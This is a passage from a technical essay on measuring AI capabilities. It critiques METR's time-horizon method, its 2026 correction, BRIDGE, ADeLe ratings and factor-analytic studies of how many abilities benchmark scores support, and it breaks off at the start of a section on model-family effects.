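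These moves depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. The model can't separate a system's overall ability from the average of its answer effects, so Luo and colleagues make the effects sum to zero over 41 answer categories, each with equal weight. Seventeen of the categories are numbers from a single counting task, which supplies 4% of the questions but gets 41% of the weight. If they had weighted the categories by number of questions instead, the fitted probabilities would be nearly the same, but the average answer effect would be zero for every system, and removing it would move none of them.

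Their own check also counts against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. The ranking from letter scoring initially correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from scoring the text without letters, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after they added effects for the option letters.

The map contains more than answer habits. In a sample of 100 systems, Luo and colleagues first accounted for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map then reduced the average loss on held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332, and the loss fell in all ten overlapping splits. The held-out answers all involved systems and questions already on the map, so these tests do not show how well it would predict a new system.

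## The case for measuring difficulty outside the systems tested

Luo and colleagues can place a question on their map only after many systems have answered it. The difficulties in the Epoch Capabilities Index and the four-axis index are also estimated from the results of tested systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, call such estimates "populational". They argue that these estimates depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are included, and so go out of date as developers release new systems.

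The slopes and difficulties that the 2PL model fits to benchmark averages depend on which systems are in the table. If the model fitted perfectly, new systems would only make the difficulties more precise, and two anchors would fix the scale permanently. Two tasks that every system fails also look equally hard, even if a person needs ten minutes for one and a week for the other.

The unit is hard to interpret too. On Epoch's index, 20 points is by definition the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so readers can't infer from a score what work a system could take over. If the analyst instead measures difficulty by a property of the task, such as how long people need for it, ability has the same unit, and adding a new system can't change the difficulty of old tasks.

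### Human time as difficulty

METR's time horizon, which correlates with Epoch's scale, works this way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, each an item. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

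With a for the slope, as before, the model is

P = σ(aᵢ(ln hᵢ − ln tⱼ)),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the system's 50% horizon. This is the 2PL with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. Unlike in the 2PL, the difficulty is known before any system takes the test, and the slope belongs to the system instead of the task. An ordinary 2PL would need 340 parameters for the 170 tasks, plus an ability for each system. METR needs two parameters per system and fits each system separately, so no other system's results can affect its horizon.

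A drawback of giving each system its own slope is that two systems' curves can cross, so one system can have the longer 50% horizon while the other has the longer 80% horizon. The ordinary 2PL does not allow this.

To find the horizon for any success rate p, take the logit of both sides, which gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(ln h − ln t), and solve for t:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/a).

At p = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and t = h. At p = 0.8, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/a). An invented system might have h = 120 minutes and a = 0.8.

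| Human time for the task | ln h − ln t | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.79 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 2.08 | 84% |
| 21 minutes | 1.74 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.39 | 25% |

The 80% horizon is 21 minutes. It would be 38 minutes with a slope of 1.2 and the same 50% horizon. Doubling the horizon always adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the ability.

According to METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system works on its own for two hours.

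### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to ln h against release date. The doubling time depends on the tasks and on the period.

| Tasks and success rate | Systems from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 2019 to early 2025 | 204 days |
| METR's tasks, 50% | 2024 | 143 days |
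| SWE-bench Verified, 50% | Late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues with rough time estimates from annotators. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the recent trend on their own tasks because only seven leading systems came out in 2024 and early 2025. Growth has stayed fast since, and METR (2026) reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

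The tracker gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The corrected figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. The newest entry, from May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### What METR corrected in March 2026

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake that METR fixed on 3 March. The cause was regularisation. METR meant to choose h and a to maximise the log-likelihood, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. Its code instead maximised

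C × (weighted log-likelihood) − Σa²,

with C = 10. The second term pulled every slope towards zero. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Flatter slopes exaggerate the horizons of strong systems. Suppose a strong system's fitted curve passes through 70% success on three-hour tasks, whatever the slope. The curve falls to 50% at 12.3 hours if the slope is 0.6 and at 10.1 hours if it is 0.7, which makes the horizon 18% shorter. For a weak system with 30% success on three-minute tasks, the same change in slope lengthens the horizon from 44 seconds to 54 seconds.

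METR's results follow this pattern. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, tended to raise those of the weakest systems, and changed those in between less. Most 80% horizons went up. The old penalty affected the strongest systems most because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which leaves few failures on long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. Since the penalty stretched the scale at both ends, the correction should also slow the long-run trend a little.

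Even without the pull towards zero, it is an open question whether each system should have its own slope. METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. At the limit, all systems share one slope, which is called complete pooling. Complete pooling had the lowest error when METR left out whole families of tasks and predicted the results. Going by METR's figures, a shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. It would also stop the systems' curves from crossing.

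With a free slope, failing easy tasks can also raise a system's estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six for earlier systems. A measure of ability shouldn't go up when a system fails more easy tasks, so a common slope looks like the better default.

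### Human time without timing people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work, and still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Repeating this for every new benchmark would be expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) still express difficulty in human time but collect no new timings.

They first fit an ordinary 2PL, with hierarchical priors, to passes and failures on single tasks from five benchmarks. These are METR's 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (office work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security challenges). The table is 51% full. For METR's tasks, they then regress the logarithm of human time on the fitted difficulty:

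ln t = intercept + slope × b.

The line has an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. If a task takes people 30 minutes, one that is two units harder should take about 153 minutes. The same line converts a system's ability into a 50% horizon.

Liu and colleagues took the strongest system from each two-month period and found that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, reaching roughly two hours by late 2025. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes. They give its doubling time as about six months in one place and seven in another.

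The R² of 0.81 overstates how good the mapping is, because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours and any sensible measure of difficulty would separate those extremes. Liu and colleagues also compared their predictions with the time the first human solver took on Cybench, where the R² was 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. That comparison left out challenges that no system solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the method sorted issues into four bands of human time better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did from written descriptions. The method therefore seems good enough for describing a benchmark, but less so for estimating how long a single task takes.

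Liu and colleagues present the doubling time as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the conversion to minutes uses METR's tasks and human times. The benchmarks also have few systems in common. In their list, only six systems have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and the newest is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. No system with METR results has results on MLE-bench or GDPval. Claude 4.5 Opus, which they rank first, has results only on SWE-bench Verified, so its horizon depends on that benchmark and on the six older systems that link it to METR's tasks.

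In a test of how much missing data matters, 70% of the responses were deleted at random, and the difficulties still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But random deletion removes some of each system's answers and seldom a whole link, so the test provides little evidence about the weakness in the chain.

BRIDGE addresses the complaint about the unit better than the complaint about populations. It still estimates difficulty from the systems in the table, so adding new systems can change the estimates, although refitting the line keeps the scale in minutes.

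### Rating what a task demands

The ADeLe Team criticises METR's horizon for reducing ability to one number, which Epoch's index also does. The team's own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint with almost the same title as the later article.

Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume, which plays much the same role as METR's task length. A rubric defines levels from 0 to 5 and above. A story about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Putting ten simple additions into one question raises its volume, but not its demand for quantitative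 reasoning. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions to check its ratings. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus.

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one scale from its success rate at each level, using only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. They fit a logistic curve to these rates and take the area under it as the ability, which is roughly the level at which the system succeeds half the time. A small reasoning system from DeepSeek scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively.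 It got only 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5.

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a different model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 systems to predict success on a question from its 19 ratings. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the forest gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model they trained on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

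These results are useful because an ordinary 2PL can't predict performance on a question that no system has answered. But they support the ratings more than the ability profiles, since the forest learns from thousands of one system's graded answers and doesn't use that system's 18 abilities.

An item response model could use the ratings too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In the linear logistic test model, difficulty is a weighted sum of measured properties of the question:

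bⱼ = w₁qⱼ₁ + w₂qⱼ₂ + …

METR's model is the simplest case, with one property, ln t, and a weight of 1. Adding a few ADeLe ratings to the model would test whether they improve on task length alone.

ADeLe's levels depend on judgement, though not on which other systems take the test. The step from level 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Each logistic fit also includes an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight. Abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on where Zhou and colleagues put that point. They say they have very few good questions at level 5 or above. The strongest of their 15 systems was OpenAI's o1, so comparing the current leaders would need harder questions and probably new levels.

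### Whose minutes, and which tasks

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Difficulty measured in human time therefore depends on the people timed instead of the systems tested. This is useful for tracking progress because the recorded times stay fixed when new systems arrive. But a two-hour horizon means two hours for a skilled newcomer to the code. The AI systems' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

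Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human sample is very small and biased. METR also counts only successful attempts, and on many of the longest tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues think this makes the recorded lengths too short, which understates what AI systems can do.

Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect on the strongest systems, inflating their horizons, because the longest recorded lengths are the most likely to be overestimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR says the true reduction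 could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

Kwa and colleagues reply that a constant error matters little for the trend. If every task takes half as long as recorded, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. They calculate that halving all horizons would delay reaching a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The reply fails if the error changes with task length. Suppose annotators estimate 5 minutes for easy tasks that take contractors 20, but estimate four-hour tasks correctly. A system that moves from the easy tasks to the hard ones then appears to gain 5.6 doublings instead of 3.6, so the estimated doubling time is 36% too short. Kwa and colleagues found an error of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, which may explain the 70-day doubling time estimated from that benchmark.

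Tasks of equal length also differ a lot in difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. One of METR's software issues, adding simple comments to ten files, took maintainers less than five minutes, but AI systems failed it in all 30 attempts. BRIDGE handles this better because it estimates a separate difficulty for each task from the systems' results.

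This variation makes the 80% horizon ambiguous, because it could refer to a typical task of a given length or to an average over all tasks of that length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, uses the average. Barry agrees with this choice and adds that if slopes varied by task, the calculation would have to account for that uncertainty too.

The mix of tasks may matter most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading systems had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the attempts on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. METR has since enlarged the set to about 230 tasks, but a few can still change the result. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes,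 almost entirely because of five research-engineering tasks where it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's confidence intervals, which allow for the choice of tasks, often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

According to the same critique, the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. This is nearly right when the goal is to rank systems. If all systems take the same tasks and share one slope, the best-fitting h makes the expected weighted number of successes equal the observed weighted number. The horizon then depends only on weighted accuracy, just as ability in the Rasch model depends only on the number of correct answers. Human times still provide the horizon's unit and allow comparisons between systems that took different tasks.

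Kwa and colleagues have a better reply on the task mix. A harder sample of tasks shortens every system's horizon, so the systems share much of the error, and the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. They also found similar trends on messier tasks, such as those with changing environments, although systems did worse on them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Rapid growth is therefore not limited to METR's tasks, but the doubling times vary widely, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

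## How many abilities the scores support

Researchers who build capability scales usually choose the number of abilities themselves. METR uses one, as does Epoch AI's general index. ADeLe has 18 scales, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab settled on four axes after comparing versions. Factor analysis can estimate the number from a table of scores. Studies that applied it to AI systems, treating each whole benchmark or subtest as an item, have found from one to eight factors.

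### Rules for counting factors

The analyst starts with the matrix of correlations between benchmarks. Its first eigenvalue is the largest variance across systems that a weighted sum of the scores can have, when each benchmark is rescaled to a variance of 1 and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of such a sum that is uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. Twelve uncorrelated benchmarks have twelve eigenvalues of 1, while twelve perfectly correlated ones have one eigenvalue of 12 and eleven of 0.

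Under the Kaiser rule, an analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variance than a single benchmark. In small samples, this rule keeps too many factors, since chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

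BIC and the Hull method can also choose the number of factors by weighing fit against complexity. Another approach is to hide some scores and check whether several factors predict them better than one. This tests whether an extra factor is useful, even if it explains little of the variance.

The share of variance a factor explains also depends on whether we count total variance or only common variance, the part that benchmarks share. Total variance also includes noise and anything else specific to each benchmark, so a factor can explain a large share of the common variance but a smaller share of the total.

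### How a spread of release dates produces one strong factor

Suppose two benchmarks test mathematics, two test coding, and the two abilities are unrelated. Among systems released on the same date, the two mathematics scores correlate at 0.6, as do the two coding scores, but mathematics scores don't correlate with coding scores. We then collect systems released evenly over three years, during which scores on every benchmark rose each year by two of the standard deviations found among systems released on the same date.

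Release date adds (2 × 3)²/12 = 3 to the variance of every benchmark and to the covariance of every pair, so a correlation of r becomes (r + 3)/(1 + 3). In the table, the first number is the correlation among systems released on the same date, and the second is the correlation in the mixed sample.

| | Mathematics 1 | Mathematics 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 1 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0.75 |
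| Mathematics 2 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 1 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0.75 |
| Coding 1 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Coding 2 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0.75 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 1 |

The eigenvalues change from 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4 to 3.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. By the Kaiser rule, there are two factors among systems of the same date but only one in the mixed sample, where it accounts for 85% of the total variance. Mathematics and coding are still separate abilities, and they correlate only because later systems are better at both. If we regressed each benchmark on release date, the residuals would have the original correlations.

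Benchmark scores correlate strongly across subjects. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five systems in common between each pair. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In its newsletter, Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities, which is part of the reason the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a single scale.

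Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. METR's time horizons cover systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank systems released so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only systems released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

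As a rough illustration, if release date accounted for half the variance in every benchmark, correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 in the mixed sample would correspond to about 0.58 and 0.36 among systems released on the same date. The gap between the two correlations would double, but mathematics and coding scores would still be correlated.

### Three factors, one factor and eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 systems from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method suggested three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 against a common threshold of 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which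 is less sensitive to small samples, also found three factors.

Two of the three factors depend heavily on which systems and tasks are in the table. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT system scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other system scored above 1.04. Those two versions account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27 systems. The language-modelling factor exists because the table includes direct tests of next-word prediction. Systems trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). A table without next-word tests, or without untuned systems, would be unlikely to show that contrast.

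Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 systems from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and kept 591 with scores on 12 tests. They expected a general factor plus four groups of abilities modelled on research into human intelligence. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, and parallel analysis indicated one factor.

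One-factor and two-factor models both fitted the scores badly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only with a general factor, a smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The final model has more structure than a single general factor, though people often cite the study as evidence for a single general ability.

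The choice of tests also strengthened the general factor. Most came from MMLU, and the three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times. Larger and newer systems also tend to be better at everything. Size probably explains more than release date here, because the systems were all fairly recent, with a median of 147 days since submission to the leaderboard. Most had between a few billion and a few tens of billions of parameters, and parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

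At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 systems on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. They chose that number using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They gave the factors names such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension, and graduate-level reasoning.

With only 60 systems for 44 tasks, the Kaiser rule is very easy to satisfy. A table of pure noise with those dimensions would have a largest eigenvalue of about 3, and its eighth-largest would still be well above 1. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance of the task most closely related to it.

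Maimon and colleagues checked the stability of their solution. When they removed 30% of the systems at random, all eight factors came back with little change. When they used six or seven factors, some of the original eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight rotated by at most 26 degrees. These checks show that the eight-factor description is reproducible on similar data, but they can't show that eight is the right number, and Maimon and colleagues say they are not claiming a uniquely correct one. They also keep the factors uncorrelated, which forces any general ability to be split across several of them.

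A comparison with Chatbot Arena ratings favours the plain average of the task scores over the average of the eight skill scores. Across the 13 systems that had these ratings, the plain average had a rank correlation with them of about 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the skill average. Maimon and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a few tasks that resemble what Arena users ask for. They may be right, but 13 systems are too few to tell.

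### What happens when size is removed

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) directly tests how far system size explains the correlations between scores. It uses the scores of 4,395 open systems on 19 subtests of BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of reasoning tasks that Luo and colleagues also mapped. Kearns fitted a logistic curve predicting scores on each subtest from the logarithm of parameter count, then correlated the residuals. After this adjustment for size, the average rank correlation between subtests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

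Size therefore explains some of the agreement between subtests but leaves much of it unexplained. Part of the rest may come from other things that help a system on every subtest but aren't reflected in its parameter count, such as more or better training data.

Parallel analysis kept five factors for the original scores and six for the residuals. In an ordinary five-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the AI models' size, and proposed a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores through a logistic curve. In that model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

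The logistic transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding a size term changed little. A version with the transformation but no size term gave almost the same split as the new model, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The comparison therefore doesn't support Kearns's claim that the new model removed a dominant factor that stood in for size. Kearns also allows factors to correlate, so two factors with similar shares may still have a large general component in common.

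Kearns then tested how well the structured model predicted the scores of stronger systems. For each subtest in turn, the model estimated abilities from the other 18, learned how those abilities related to the hidden subtest among the weakest 80% of systems, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. It did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtest, about working out when someone was free, accounts for 70% of the gap in average error. The result is much stronger evidence against using size alone than for preferring one type of factor over another.

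| Study | Systems | Tests | Average correlation | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1, then a general and a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not given | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

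The number of tests limits how many factors a study can find, because each factor needs several tests to define it. Twelve tests could hardly support eight factors, while 44 can. The number of systems also matters because it changes the size of the random eigenvalues. For Kearns's table, these stay below about 1.15, so parallel analysis works almost like the Kaiser rule and even a modest factor passes. The increase from three factors in 2023 to five or eight in later studies therefore isn't evidence of a change in AI systems.

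### One capability or many

Applying several rules to the same scores shows what the rule contributes. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), by the same Zhu whose study of AI prices used shrinkage, does this for recent systems and also runs a prediction test. The data are a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. One operator runs every benchmark with the same software, which removes one source of noise that affects most score tables.

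The main question was whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that other benchmarks don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of tools. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers work at a command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking put the system in the role of a service agent. The other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, physics, long documents and following instructions. 421 system configurations met the coverage rules, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main analyses use those 96.

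Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before capturing the data but deposited the plan publicly only later. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second was 0.91, below both the random-data threshold of 1.57 and the Kaiser threshold of 1, so both rules keep one factor. BIC selects four factors on the same scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor by parallel analysis, using 156 systems and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. That factor explained 75% of the total variance.

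A single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors anyway to measure how dominant the first was. The first accounted for 74.5%. It was also related to release date, with an R² of 0.505 for a logistic curve and 0.477 for a straight line.

Zhu then regressed every benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The plan required a fall of at least 15 points, so Zhu counts this test as failed. The uncertainty matters more than the narrow miss, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points.

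The share also varies considerably with the choice of method and sample. Before date adjustment, it is 94.5% with rank correlations and 91.8% with logit scores, instead of 74.5%. When Zhu kept only one configuration per base system, which left 89, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points after date adjustment. The first factor is clearly associated with release date, but these data are weak evidence about how much of the factor's dominance disappears once date is removed.

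Adjusting for release date removes differences that reflect real progress, because later systems have better training data and methods. The adjusted analysis shows how systems differ beyond what their release dates predict, rather than how they differ overall.

The test for a separate economic factor failed more clearly, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after date adjustment. However, in the exploratory three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor.

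| Benchmark | Loading on the exploratory "economic" factor |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 1.01 |
| GDPval | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 |

The label doesn't fit the factor very well. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loads on it more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks do. Zhu's plan classed Terminal-Bench Hard as economic, but the analysis put it under scientific coding. The factor also correlates at 0.67 with one of the other two factors. It could reflect persistence over many steps, care in avoiding mistakes, or something else, and 96 configurations are too few to distinguish these explanations.

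### Better predictions from several factors

The prediction test led to a different conclusion. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, once using only their average and once using three factor scores. To avoid data leakage, Zhu re-estimated the factors in every round without the hidden benchmark or the systems whose scores were being predicted.

With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced squared error on standardized scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Elastic net, another linear method, gave a reduction of 0.036. The gain held for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The gain was 0.021 with two factors,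 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five.

The result reversed with methods based on decision trees. Using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so ridge regression became the main one only later. That choice is reasonable because ridge had the lowest error with either set of inputs, but the positive result holds only for linear methods.

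The way Zhu computed the factor scores may explain the reversal. The scores used for prediction leave out much of what each factor shares with the others, so a system's overall strength is spread over all three. This would also explain why the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, a surprisingly small share for such a dominant factor. A linear method can easily add the three scores, but a decision tree splits on one score at a time and needs many splits to approximate their sum, which is difficult with 96 systems. Using the average avoids this problem because it gives the tree overall strength as a single number.

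The linear gain could come from better weights rather than from additional abilities, but the effect of better weights is probably small. A plain average gives noisy and reliable benchmarks the same weight, so better weights could reduce the error even if all the benchmarks measured the same ability. If the benchmarks had only one ability in common, with loadings of 0.95 on six of the eleven and 0.8 on the other five, ideal weights would reduce the squared error by less than 0.01. Zhu could settle this by using the score from a one-factor model as the baseline.

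Three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, with an average improvement of 0.048 across the eight. The inputs used to predict each economic benchmark also included the other economic benchmarks. The test therefore supports more than one ability in the table as a whole, but it doesn't support a distinct economic ability.

### Why the two tests can disagree

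The invented mathematics and coding benchmarks show how this can happen. There are two abilities in this example, but the second eigenvalue in the mixed sample is only 0.4, so the Kaiser rule keeps one factor and parallel analysis would too. The second ability is still useful for prediction. A plain average of the other three benchmarks explains 74% of the variance in the first mathematics benchmark, while a regression that gives more weight to the second mathematics benchmark explains 82%.

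Parallel analysis is especially strict when the first factor is strong, because its threshold for the second eigenvalue comes from random tables with no strong first factor, which leave more variance for the second. Zhu's twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second is 0.91, or 37% of that remainder, and it would have to be 64% to reach the threshold of 1.57. A fairer comparison would simulate tables that have one strong factor and no others, then check whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than the simulated ones.

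Zhu also points out that 96 configurations are few for the structural test but enough to detect a small improvement in prediction. So even if only one factor is kept, there may be other abilities that are too small to satisfy that rule in that sample. Better prediction shows that one average misses something, but not how many abilities there are or what to call them.

Even among systems released in the same month, a general factor may not be a basic property of AI, because the systems differ in other ways that could raise or lower scores on every benchmark at once. Zhu's table includes small and large systems, and some appear several times with different reasoning settings. Repeating the analysis on only the strongest system from each developer, within a single half-year, would remove most of these differences, but it would leave far too few systems for a factor analysis of twelve benchmarks.

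## Whether model families need their own term

Most score tables contain many related models. A developer releases several versions of a model, offers each at different levels of reasoning effort, and may let outsiders fine-tune it (train it further). Related models can share a level of ability, meaning they are all strong or all weak, or a profile, meaning they are good and bad at the same tasks.

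### Level and profile

The intercept α_f in the partial-pooling model captures a family's level, because it enters the equation for ability. A profile needs a separate term in the equation for scores. With a whole benchmark as the item,

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + γ_fj + εᵢⱼ, with γ_fj ~ N(0, κ²).

The new term γ_fj is a family-by-benchmark interaction. It measures, in logits, how far systems from family f perform above or below what their ability predicts on benchmark j. Psychometricians call this differential functioning between families.

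In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the average family's ability.

| Family | Term | Coding test | Vision test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 50% | 50% |
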